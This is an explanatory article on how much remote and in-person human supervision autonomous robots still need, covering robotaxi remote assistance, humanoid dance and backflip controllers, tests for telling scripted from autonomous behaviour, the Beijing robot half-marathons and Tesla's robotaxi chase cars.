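# Remote human supervision of autonomous robots: how much oversight they still need

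## What do the people who supervise a robot from a distance do?

Remote supervisors watch, advise, steer or rescue a robot that otherwise runs on its own software. Robotaxis, delivery robots, drones, humanoids and robot arms can all have such supervisors, even when their makers call them autonomous. Some supervisors use a joystick for the whole job, while others only answer an occasional question and never touch the controls. A passer-by cannot tell which kind of supervision a robot has, and the terms used to describe it are often unclear. TRB's *Remote Assistance and Teleoperation for Automated Vehicle Operations*, a session at a transport research conference, started from the complaint that the field uses its terms inconsistently.

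For example, a wheeled delivery robot, about knee-high, is carrying groceries along a pavement when it comes to a fallen branch that blocks the whole pavement. The robot could get past by dropping off the kerb and rolling a few metres along the road. What happens next depends on how its owner has arranged the supervision.

### One branch, four arrangements

In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot's movements directly. When the robot is a road vehicle, engineers call this remote driving. If a branch blocks the pavement, for example, the operator looks at it through the robot's cameras, drives the robot off the kerb with a joystick, waits for a van to pass and steers back onto the pavement. The operator makes every moment-to-moment decision and must also notice hazards, such as a cyclist coming up from behind.

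This makes teleoperation sensitive to latency, the delay in sending information between robot and person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. The link carries advice to its robotaxis, not steering commands. At 250 milliseconds each way, even a command sent instantly would reach a robot half a second after the event that prompted it. In that time, a robot at walking pace covers about 70 centimetres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour about seven metres. The operator's thinking time adds to the delay, and engineers count it separately.

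In remote assistance, the robot still steers itself. It stops at the branch and sends pictures and a question. A person answers or suggests a plan, such as a short detour along the road. The robot's software then decides whether and how to carry out the plan, and handles waiting for the van. The British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles (BSI, 2023) also excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

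Seven American companies described their remote supervision to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote for the driverless-truck company Aurora that its specialists can only advise, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The robotaxi developer Motional wrote that when its car detects an unusual situation, it stops and sends the remote agent a description and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area. The software checks the surroundings again when the car is about to move, and keeps it stopped if something is in the way.

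The weak point of this arrangement is that, when nobody is watching continuously, the software has to detect that it is in difficulty. If it mistakes a branch for a shadow, it sends no question, and the person who could have helped never learns of the problem. In their letters, the companies say a good deal about how the software checks human advice but much less about how reliably it asks for advice when it should. They were also describing their own systems to a senator who wanted to know whether anyone was driving the cars remotely, so each company had a reason to play down the human role.

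In remote monitoring, a person watches one or more robots for problems through their telemetry (the data they send about their own state and surroundings) and decides when to step in. The robot still steers itself. Suppose it shuffles to and fro in front of the branch and never sends a request. The monitor sees that its dot on the map has not moved for four minutes, opens the camera view, and then either gives advice or takes over with the joystick. Monitoring is therefore a way of deciding when one of the other arrangements should begin. Companies also combine these arrangements. The robotaxi company Zoox told the senator in its letter that its remote staff monitor the fleet, and also that they are not "in the loop" until the software sends a request. Working out how many robots one monitor can manage is a separate and hard problem.

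Finally, someone may have to be there in person. A chase team follows the robot on foot or in a vehicle. The team may see the branch before the robot does, and can press a stop button, carry the robot around the branch or drag the branch away. The robot may still choose its own movements, but the team shares the duty to notice trouble and can end the run at any moment. Field staff who come only when summoned have a lighter job because someone else has already noticed the problem. Motional keeps such staff for situations its remote agents cannot resolve, and the car waits where it stopped until they arrive.

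Any of these people may make an intervention, which is any human action that changes what the robot does during operation, from a one-word answer to a physical rescue. This definition is deliberately broad, but counting interventions can still give odd results. A monitor who watches a screen for an hour without affecting the robot has worked the whole hour but made no interventions. An operator who steers around the branch has made one intervention or several dozen, depending on whether the log records sessions or joystick movements. If the software resolves its own question before anyone replies, the question counts as a request for help but not as an intervention.

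### From undersea arms to driving levels

The idea of a person who starts a machine, watches it and corrects it predates the delivery robot. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control unmanned submersibles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build an undersea robot that worked alone, so the practical course was to give a remotely controlled arm a modest computer. In one experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator stored a short program for taking a nut off a bolt: grip, turn half a circle, pull, measure the force, and turn again if the nut resisted. The arm then ran the program without further help, and the operator could take over at once by pulling on the control stick.

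Thomas Sheridan called this relationship supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy describe it in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* as the human work of starting, watching and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Engineers commonly split that work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened. A count of interventions includes only the fourth step. In the branch example, someone plans the delivery, gives the robot an address, watches it, gets it past the obstacle, and marks the pavement as blocked so that the next robot takes another street.

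In 2014 the engineering association SAE International first issued J3016, a formal vocabulary for how people and automated systems divide the work of driving road vehicles. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who performs two jobs. The first is the driving task, which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The second is the fallback, which is what has to happen when the system fails or leaves the conditions its engineers built it for.

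At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the driving task and supervises the rest. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals, with at least several seconds' notice. At Level 4, the system also handles the fallback and can bring the vehicle without human help to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull off the road and park, or it may stop in the lane. The delivery robot stopped in front of its branch is in a minimal risk condition as long as it stands there safely, though it may block a wheelchair user's way. Level 5 is Level 4 without the restriction to particular conditions.

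*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard started as common terminology for a technical field and later grew to cover human roles, then fleet operations and remote assistance centres. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, called the remote terms one of its thorniest issues. In her example, which is much like the fallen branch, a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the driverless car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car is Level 3 if a person in the operations centre steers it round by joystick, which is remote driving, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the car performs the manoeuvre on its own, which is remote assistance.

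The same car, obstacle and remote worker can therefore yield two different levels, and a company that wants the higher one has a strong incentive to describe its staff as assistants. The boundary is also less sharp than the example suggests, because SAE lists planning manoeuvres as a driving task, and somebody who draws a path round an obstacle is close to doing that. Most of the companies offer some version of the same defence, that the software can still reject the path. SAE International also allows a Level 4 vehicle to accept a remote driver, provided that it can reach a minimal risk condition without one. On that reading, Tesla's practice of letting staff move a robotaxi directly at low speed as a last resort does not necessarily determine the car's level, which depends on whether the car needs them to reach that condition.

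### What a level leaves open

SAE International bases its levels of automation on the role that each party is expected to play by design, and explicitly not on actual performance. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on, for example, still has the role of driver. Level 4 therefore doesn't imply that a car rarely needs help. A car that requests advice at every second junction and one that requests it once a month can both be Level 4, as long as the software does the driving and can stop the car safely by itself.

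A level also holds only within an operating domain, the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which a robot has been approved to work. SAE's term is operational design domain, and ACT Research's *What is Operational Design Domain* quotes its definition as the specific conditions in which engineers mean a system to function. Operators can make a domain easier. Keep the delivery robot on a treeless campus in dry weather and it will meet few branches; send it down an avenue in November and the calls will come in, with the same software and the same level. (Strictly speaking the delivery robot has no SAE level at all, because the standard covers motor vehicles on roads. People borrow the numbers for other robots by analogy.)

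Outsiders have to ask the operators how often people help, and Senator Markey did. Interiano, answering for Aurora, said the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and robotaxis, withheld its figures as confidential and wrote that numbers without a common standard could mislead. That is a fair point about comparisons between companies, but without the figures outsiders know little besides the level.

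Motional gave figures for help with unusual stationary obstacles, such as branches. These made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026, a drop the company credits to better lane changes and avoidance. The improvement may well be real, but these figures are shares of all calls. They would be the same if the number of obstacle calls had stayed at 90 while total calls rose from 100 to 1,500. Without calls per mile or per hour, outsiders can't tell how much less help the cars need.

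### Why keep a person at all?

Even a complete count would leave open why the person is there, and the reason matters for whether the job will ever go away.

Sometimes the robot cannot do the task. The delivery robot has no arm, so if the branch also blocks the road, someone has to come and move it. In other cases, the robot's software detects the branch but cannot determine how to respond. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes remote assistance as guidance for situations beyond what the vehicle is designed to handle, which saves the operator the cost and delay of sending someone to free the vehicle. Robots need less of this help as their engineering improves.

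In other cases the robot may be able to get round the branch, but nobody has yet shown that it can. May Mobility's remote agents approve driving choices that the vehicle has proposed and that fall outside its "pre-approved" behaviour. Waymo's cars may also request context even when the software could confidently proceed. Neither company gives lack of proof as its reason, but both arrangements are consistent with that reason.

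It takes many trials to show that a robot no longer needs supervision. If it gets around 300 branches without a mishap, and the branches are independent and alike, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about once in a hundred attempts. Lowering that limit to once in ten thousand takes about 30,000 attempts without a mishap, and a software change may cast doubt on the earlier ones. A person can therefore keep supervising long after the robot has stopped needing help, and the log won't show which of their approvals were needed to prevent a failure.

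People sometimes want a human to be answerable for a robot, however capable it is. SAE International lists serving as the "responsible agent" towards police, emergency services and other authorities among the functions of running a driverless fleet. The list only describes practice, and legal requirements are a separate matter. If the delivery robot has dropped into the road and stopped in front of a fire engine, the crew needs someone who can be reached, who can order the robot to move, and who will answer for it afterwards. That person need not watch a screen or be skilled with a joystick, and better software does not remove the need for that person.

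## How does pre-programmed motion differ from autonomous action?

How much supervision a robot needs depends on which decisions its own software makes, and that is hard to tell by watching it. A humanoid doing a backflip on stage may be repeating a routine that engineers programmed, copying a person in a sensor suit, or choosing its own next move. Pre-programmed motion follows a sequence set in advance, even if the robot corrects its balance along the way. Task autonomy is the robot's ability to choose and adjust its actions to reach a goal in conditions nobody scripted. A robot can combine the two at the same moment because its behaviour has several layers.

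### Five layers of behaviour

A humanoid robot fetching a cup from the next room has to stay upright, place its feet, find the way, open the door before it reaches for the cup, and respond sensibly if it drops the cup. Engineers divide robot software in various ways, and the five layers below are one convenient split.

| Layer | Scripted | Teleoperated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control and balance | Joints run through stored angles without correction | A person sets each joint of an arm | Software adjusts the joints many times a second to keep the robot upright |
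| Gait | The robot takes a fixed series of steps | The robot's legs copy an operator's legs | Software places each foot to suit the ground |
| Navigation | The robot follows a stored path | A person steers with a joystick | Software plans a route round obstacles |
| Choice of task steps | The robot works through a stored list | A person picks each step | Software picks the next step from what the cameras show |
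| Recovery from failure | The same get-up motion follows every fall | A person guides the hand back to the dropped cup | Software detects what went wrong and tries another way |

A single robot can fit more than one column. In *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a person set a humanoid's speed and direction by joystick while software moved its legs, so the navigation was teleoperated and the gait was autonomous. The same system could also walk to a destination and avoid obstacles, which moves navigation into the last column, though a person still chose the destination.

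When a robot copies a person's whole body, the operator supplies the movement, and software on the robot presumably keeps it from falling over. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) describes a video released in November 2026 by Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids, in which its robots reproduce operators' punches, running and a somersault. The operators wear sensor straps and gloves. An acrobatic robot can therefore be teleoperated, which many viewers would not expect. Unitree claims a delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds but has not published how it measured this.

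Balance is the exception when control methods are mixed. A humanoid that moves freely on two legs almost certainly balances itself, whoever chooses its movements, because remote commands would arrive too late. The dancing robot described below updates its joint targets every 20 milliseconds, so seven updates would pass before a remote command arrived, even over a link as fast as the one to Waymo's American centres. Calling a humanoid autonomous only because it balances itself therefore tells the public very little about how its movements are chosen.

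### How engineers make a robot dance

*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) documents the process in unusual detail. Shehata wanted a Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kilograms with 29 powered joints, to perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance in which the arms stay overhead for long stretches.

The work started from an ordinary instructional video of a professional dancer. Software estimated her three-dimensional pose in each of 1,032 frames, or 43 seconds of video. The software failed on a second video, of the men's dance, because parts of the body were hidden from the single camera.

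Engineers next fit the human motion to the robot's body, a step called retargeting. *RL from Physical Feedback* describes one method, in which software reshapes a digital human to match the robot's proportions, then adjusts the pose until the joints line up. Shehata ended up with a table in which each row holds the body's position and orientation and the angle of every joint at one instant. The resulting motion looks like the dance, but retargeting doesn't account for balance, so a robot that simply ran through the angles would soon fall.

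A controller therefore has to learn to follow the table without falling. It does so in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a score, on 2,048 simulated robots at once. The scoring method comes from Liao and colleagues. For chosen parts of the body, the program measures the average squared error *e* between the robot and the reference motion, separately for position, orientation, speed of travel and speed of rotation. Each of the four earns

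exp(−*e* / σ²)

where σ sets how large an error counts as serious. Perfect tracking earns 1, and an error equal to σ² earns about 0.37. The program adds the four terms and subtracts penalties for jerky commands, for joints close to their limits and for body parts that hit each other. Training also varies conditions such as floor friction, so that the controller can cope with a real robot that differs a little from the simulated one.

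The robot then performs the dance. In the design that Liao and colleagues describe, the controller receives the reference motion's joint angles and speeds for the current moment, which indicate how far the dance has progressed. It also receives the torso's deviation from its intended position, the state of the robot's joints and body, and its own previous command, but no camera input. From these inputs it computes new targets for the joints, 50 times a second on Shehata's robot.

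Shehata reasonably objects to the idea that humanoids "play back" motion, because the controller departs from the reference motion whenever balance requires it. But elapsed time still determines which movement comes next. Each trained controller can perform only one dance, and even a small change to the choreography requires another training run, which takes about two hours on a single consumer graphics card.

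His early versions fell after about ten seconds. A later one got through the 43-second dance three times in a row, then fell at the abrupt ending, and someone caught it by hand. After more changes, the robot danced for 9.7 minutes without a safety rope. It lost and regained its balance several times and finished about 1.5 metres behind where it started. It still falls on soft foam flooring. A person starts the performance with one remote request and can end it with another.

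### What a backflip proves

Even scripted athletic motion requires capable hardware and control. To land a flip, a robot needs motors that deliver a lot of power very quickly, a frame that survives the impact, and sensors that track its body as it spins. Its controller then has a fraction of a second to correct the landing. A script can't supply these abilities, and a robot without them would be poorly suited to work among people. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that performances serve to make robots more stable and that the ability to move is a prerequisite for intelligent robots.

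Shehata's robot danced with a dexterous hand weighing about half a kilogram on each wrist, but the fingers never moved. The hands were just extra weight, so the performance doesn't show whether the robot could pick up a cup. Endurance events such as the Beijing half-marathon add evidence about heat, wear and batteries, but not about whether a robot can handle objects.

### From camera image to action

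A robot that fetches the cup by itself needs a controller that responds to the cup. One current approach is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write such a policy as

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *l*)

At time *t*, the policy π computes the next action, *a*ₜ, from the robot's observation, *o*ₜ, and the instruction, *l*. It follows no reference motion or clock. An attempt succeeds if the objects end up as instructed, whatever path the arm took.

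The difference between this and the dance can be smaller in practice than in principle, because these policies learn from recorded demonstrations and may learn the demonstrated path along with the task, or instead of it. Zhou and colleagues tested for this in simulation with policies that scored above 90 per cent on the standard version of the benchmark. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the arm was supposed to pick up, the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it made nearly the same movement as before. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *LIBERO-Plus* that one policy did about as well on a set of object-handling tasks without an instruction as with one.

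A network with a camera can behave much like a script. To find out whether it does, someone has to change the scene and see if the robot's behaviour changes too.

### Move the table 20 centimetres

Suppose a robot has to take a cup from a table, and overnight a cleaner pushes the table 20 centimetres to the left.

If an object on a table is no longer where it was, a motion-tracking controller of the kind used for robot dances still reaches for the old position and closes the robot's hand without grasping the object. The controller has no input describing the table, so if the arm hits the table's edge, it treats the impact as a disturbance and pushes the arm back towards the reference motion.

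Some robots also use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to work out where they are in the room. This corrects the kind of drift that left Shehata's robot 1.5 metres out of place. But if the software locates only the robot, the robot will still reach for the wrong spot when the table isn't where the program assumes. The software has to locate the table as well, and something has to adjust the reach to match.

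With teleoperation, the operator sees the cup and moves the robot's hand 20 centimetres further. A bystander who sees the robot adapt smoothly might well credit its software.

The vision-language-action policy should adapt too, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object, success fell to zero beyond 0.2 units for two policies, OpenVLA and pi0, and beyond about 0.4 units for the newer pi0.5. The arms kept heading for the object's old position. These units do not convert directly into centimetres on a real table. Fei and colleagues report a smaller drop for pi0, from 94.2 to 70.4 per cent, but their layout changes included both moved targets and added clutter, and pi0 handled the clutter well. A newer policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still lost 21.3 percentage points under layout changes and ended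 at 67.3 per cent. All of these results come from simulations. They suggest that a recent policy would often, but not reliably, find the moved cup, whereas the dance controller would find it only by luck.

### Tests an observer can apply

Moving the table is also the easiest test for someone watching a demonstration, provided the observer, not the maker, picks the new position. The shift has to be large enough that a wide grip can't compensate for it. A robot that still picks up the cup isn't replaying a fixed path, though it may have an operator. A miss doesn't prove that the robot was following a script, since the simulated policies also missed despite using camera images.

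An unfamiliar object tests whether the robot responds to what is in front of it, though a human operator controlling the robot would also pass easily. When Zhou and colleagues put a tin of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup. Outsiders rarely know what a maker used in training, so they can't be sure that an object is new to the robot, but an unusual object they bring themselves is a better choice than anything the maker provides.

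Interruptions need more careful interpretation, because each one tests a particular layer of control. A shove tests balance, and a robot performing a pre-programmed dance can pass by regaining its footing and rejoining the routine at the point it would have reached by then. Taking the cup out of the robot's hand tests the choice of task steps. A scripted robot continues its serving motions without the cup, while an autonomous or teleoperated one may go back for it. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a surprise, on top of the delay in the link, so an operator is unlikely if the robot turns back for the cup faster than that in footage at true speed. A slower response could come from either an operator or software.

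Uncut, repeated trials prevent the maker from showing only the best take and give some idea of reliability, but even a hundred perfect runs would not show who was in control. A few successes are also weak evidence of reliability, as with the delivery robot and its branches. Three in a row, as in Shehata's 43-second dance, are compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent.

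A skilled operator can get a robot through all of these tests, so the observer must also ask who could send it commands. The maker can answer by opening the control room, sharing the command log or running the robot with its radio link off. Turning off the link rules out a remote operator but not a script, so this test works best if the observer also moves the table. It also helps if the maker specifies which layer of control was autonomous, because "autonomous" could mean that the robot chose what to do or only that it balanced without help.

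### The Gala, Optimus and a trade fair

On 16 February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed martial arts at China's Spring Festival Gala, a televised New Year show. They vaulted over tables, handled weapons and changed formation while running. Unitree's *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) called the routine the world's first "fully autonomous" performance of its kind, and Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026) repeated the description as fact. The research firm IDC (2026) judged the robots physically autonomous but largely pre-programmed and choreographed for the event.

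IDC's account fits the details better. A Unitree employee told CGTN that the team had refined each move to match the music and the human performers to within 0.1 seconds, which is hard to do unless the sequence is fixed. But the robots did more than Shehata's dancer. Unitree says they combined lidar with data from their own bodies to find and correct their positions during the routine, while a central system kept dozens of them in step. The robots therefore balanced autonomously and, if that account is accurate, also corrected their positions autonomously, but they followed a script for what to do next.

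The tests reveal little about the Gala performance, because hardly anyone could apply them. CGTN presents the table vaults as a sign that the robots can judge their position relative to obstacles, but it reports no run in which someone moved a table. People did pull on the robots' weapons, but in rehearsed scenes. The stage was also very favorable to the robots. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* points to its flat, high-friction surface and preset lighting, and also raises the possibility of remote control. Nothing Unitree describes would require remote control, but the company did not say what its staff were doing during the show.

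Tesla's October 2024 event was almost the reverse. Its Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests, who moved about, interrupted and asked whatever they liked. The guests were unintentionally applying several of the tests, and a scripted robot would have failed within minutes. Bloomberg reported a few days later that staff elsewhere had controlled many of the interactions, while the robots walked using their own software. The adaptability that impressed people came largely from these staff, and people could have known this only if someone had told them.

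At IFA, the Berlin electronics fair, in September 2026, people sometimes visibly helped the robots. BGR's *The 5 Best Humanoid Robots Of IFA 2026* (2026) reports that staff often took PrimeBOT's Q1, a humanoid half a metre tall, by the hand to walk it around between kung-fu displays. Its owner can also control it by voice, app or remote control. The article also describes Booster Robotics' K1 playing football and celebrating like Cristiano Ronaldo even after kicking the ball away from the goal. The celebration looks like a stored routine because it didn't depend on the result, though someone with a remote could have triggered it as a joke.

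Unitree's G1s danced in formation at the same fair, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese-made robots steal the show at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that some swayed or fell out of step. This is weak evidence about who controls them, since scripted robots also sway while they correct their balance. Xiaomi's CyberOne returned visitors' fist bumps and completed a heart shape with its hand. These responses depend on what the visitor does, but the article does not state whether software or an operator recognised the visitor's gestures.

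### What makers disclose in their videos

Most people see these robots only in videos, so they can't move an object to see how the robot responds. They depend on the maker's label, and there is no solid count of how often makers provide one. The closest is a small tally in Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). On 28 October 2026, the site checked ten videos from six makers for a statement, in the video or on the maker's page, of how the robot was controlled. Three videos, all from the American company Figure, claimed autonomy. One, from AGIBOT, had a partial label. Five had no label: three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X.

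Ten videos chosen by one website can't give an industry-wide rate, and the labels are the makers' own claims. A missing label isn't evidence that a person was operating the robot. Unitree marked a different post "Fully Autonomous" that September, so its labelling varies between videos.

Companies can label autonomy more precisely. In October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, a home robot from 1X, and a remote operator carried out the chores. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told a reviewer that every action that on-screen text marked as AI in a video of the robot was fully autonomous. Such labels at least let viewers tell which scenes the company says were autonomous. Figure has published a stricter rule for its trials in unfamiliar homes, under which an attempt ends and counts as a failure if a person has to step in for safety.

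## Why do engineers still follow some robots in person?

Figure's rule works only if somebody is close enough to the robot to step in. Some robots still travel with a chase team for that purpose. The team can easily cost more than the job the robot is doing, so companies have a strong incentive to withdraw it early. Whether that is safe depends on what the team was doing and how often it had to step in.

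### What a remote operator can't do

A remote operator who sees that a humanoid has fallen can tell it to get up, but if the fall has broken an ankle joint, someone has to lift the robot off the road. Someone also has to be there if the battery runs out, which may cut the video link and prevent the operator from seeing what has happened.

An engineer can stop a robot more quickly from close by. At arm's length, the engineer can press a button on the robot's body, which works without a mobile network. The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in 2026 averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, or seven metres a second. At that speed, over a slow link with a half-second round trip, it would travel 3.5 metres before a remote stop command arrived.

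A humanoid is also harder to stop than a car, because a two-legged robot generally falls over if someone cuts the power to its motors, while a car with its brakes on stays where it is. A person beside the robot can catch it, as happened with Shehata's dancing robot, or at least move people out of the way before cutting the power. Protecting bystanders is a large part of the work in public places, because a toddler who runs up to a robot won't listen to a voice from its loudspeaker.

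The team also notices things the robot has no sensor for. An engineer may smell hot insulation, hear a knee start to rattle, or see smoke from a part of the body that no camera covers. These faults may never appear in the telemetry, or appear only after something has broken.

### Beijing, April 2025

On 19 April 2025, about 20 humanoids started a 21.1-kilometre half-marathon in E-Town, a technology district in the south of Beijing. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025), robots could run autonomously, follow along, or take remote commands from engineers. Teams could change batteries and bring in backup robots. Aid stations supplied batteries and tools, and support vehicles patrolled the route to make emergency repairs.

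Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes a race in which most operators ran alongside their robots with joysticks and some robots were on leashes. Minibuses followed with engineers and substitute robots. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, ran behind a man with a signalling device on his lower back. It followed his route but balanced and placed its feet on its own. It fell once, used three batteries and finished in 2 hours 40 minutes.

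The teams had to deal with several failures during the race. Little Giant, a robot 75 centimetres tall, paused after smoke came out of its head. A much larger robot lost control and crashed into the barricade separating it from the human runners. VnExpress' *70% of humanoids fail to finish world’s first humanoid half-marathon* describes handlers spraying robots with water to cool them, and a robot that fell apart and had to be duct-taped together. Another, Shennong, spun in circles, hit a wall and pulled its handlers down. Following a robot closely therefore puts its handlers at risk, which is another reason to want the practice to end.

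Reports differ on how many robots finished. Fortune reports that four of 21 finished within the four-hour limit. Smithsonian Magazine reports that six of 21 finished, so two presumably came in late. Newsday's *No sweat* (2025), an Associated Press report, lists 20 teams instead of 21 robots. Six finishers out of 20 would match the 70 per cent failure rate in the VnExpress headline.

Some of the teams that finished also needed more than one robot to cover the distance. One team crossed the line third but dropped to fourth because it had used three substitute robots, which added more than an hour of penalties to its time.

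### The same race a year later

The E-Town official Liang Liang told China Daily (2025) that the organisers wanted "far less reliance on human operators" in the second race, held on 19 April 2026. The field grew to 102 teams, and 46 per cent finished, up from about 30 per cent. In *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, a report from the state-run Global Times, Tao, Chen and Niu (2026) count 47 finishers, 18 with autonomous navigation and 29 under remote control.

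Other reports give the autonomous share as "about 40%" or "nearly half". In March, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) put autonomous teams at 38 per cent of those taking part. The "about 40%" is the organisers' figure, reported in PBS News' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), and looks like the same number rounded. The share among finishers, 18 of 47, was also 38 per cent. "Nearly half" comes from a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026). None of the published counts supports it, so it is probably loose rounding.

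The two matching percentages imply that autonomous and remote-controlled robots finished at about the same rate, though the reports do not say so. If 38 per cent of the 102 teams started in the autonomous category, that makes about 39 teams, of which 18 finished. About 63 teams started under remote control and 29 finished, so the completion rate was about 46 per cent in both groups. This is only an estimate, because the line-up may have changed between March and the race, but it gives no sign that having a person at the controls made a robot more likely to finish. The failures may have had more to do with joints, heat and balance than with finding the way.

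The scoring favoured autonomy by design. 胡 and 王 (2026), in *跑得真快!”50分26秒,“闪电”夺冠!*, a People's Daily report, give the formula:

final time = net running time × coefficient + penalties

Remote-controlled robots had their finishing times multiplied by 1.2, while autonomous robots' times were unchanged. The first robot across the line, a remote-controlled "Lightning" built by the phone maker Honor, took 48 minutes 19 seconds, which became 57 minutes 59 seconds. An autonomous robot of the same model took 50 minutes 26 seconds and won by seven and a half minutes. The remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat it.

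Officials chose the coefficient of 1.2 to encourage teams to enter autonomous robots, so it doesn't measure how much a human operator contributes. Of these two robots, the one with the operator had a raw result only about 4 per cent better. Any coefficient above about 1.05 would have produced the same winning order.

### How much help the 2026 rules allowed

People still followed the robots in 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced that remote operators had to stay in their vehicles unless it was absolutely necessary to leave them. *Who is Winner?* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) reports that a judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot, including the autonomous ones, and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalty times. The judges were there more to observe than to rescue the robots, but every robot had a person close behind it.

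Autonomous robots were also allowed some human help. 李 (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports that the rules limited human intervention in this category to four situations, but does not list them. The omission matters because a robot that people could redirect when it got lost would be much less autonomous than one they could help only with things like battery changes and falls. The organisers had also promised each team an assistant to help map the course, so "autonomous navigation" may have meant following a road the robot already had a map of.

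Some robots in a Beijing half-marathon still needed rescuing. One fell flat at the start and another bumped into a barrier. Photographs in Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026) show team members checking a humanoid that had fallen on the course and handlers catching up with their robot at the finish.

The second photograph points to a change that had little to do with software. In 2025, the winner averaged about eight kilometres an hour, so an engineer could jog next to it. Hardly anyone can run beside a robot going 25 kilometres an hour, and a person in a golf cart can't catch one as it falls. The fastest robots had become too fast for engineers to stay within reach, and the organisers relied instead on separate lanes to keep people safe.

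The race is good evidence that some humanoids can run 21 kilometres along a prepared route without a joystick, but much weaker evidence that they can do it without a chase team, because the published results don't show how often people intervened. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026) sets the next race for 18 April 2027, with detailed rules to be published later. A count of interventions for each robot would be more informative than another record time.

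### The cars behind Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car, usually in the passenger seat, to watch the driving and step in if needed. On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, announced rides with "no safety monitor in the car".

Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, filmed one of the first Tesla robotaxi rides in Austin without a safety monitor on board. Landymore, in *There’s Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi*, describes two black Teslas behind the red robotaxi in the video. Tegtmeyer called the follower a "chase car" and guessed that Tesla was using it for validation. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* reported that the safety monitors had moved into the trailing cars. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety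 Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, drew the same conclusion and expected the followers to stay as long as the software had limits that required people.

The video is good evidence that cars were following this robotaxi, but it doesn't show what the people in them could do, or that every driverless ride had an escort. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose. Someone in a following car can't reach the robotaxi's brake pedal. Without a radio stop button or remote controls, that person offers less protection in an emergency than an employee in the passenger seat. The following car can still keep other traffic from driving close behind the robotaxi, and its crew can reach a stranded passenger in about a minute.

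Six days later, Musk told investors that as of "maybe yesterday or so, we actually don't even have a chase car", according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*. This is the closest thing to a confirmation that Tesla had used one. If he was right about the date, Tesla escorted its public driverless rides for less than a week. He gave no figures to explain why that was enough.

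*Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin* (Awan, 2026) reports that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" among the rest of the fleet, according to its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy. The other cars kept their monitors. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the period up to mid-February, and an employee would have been on board for nearly all of that driving. The fourteen crashes can't be turned into a rate without the distance driven, and they are weak evidence of how the cars behave without an employee on board.

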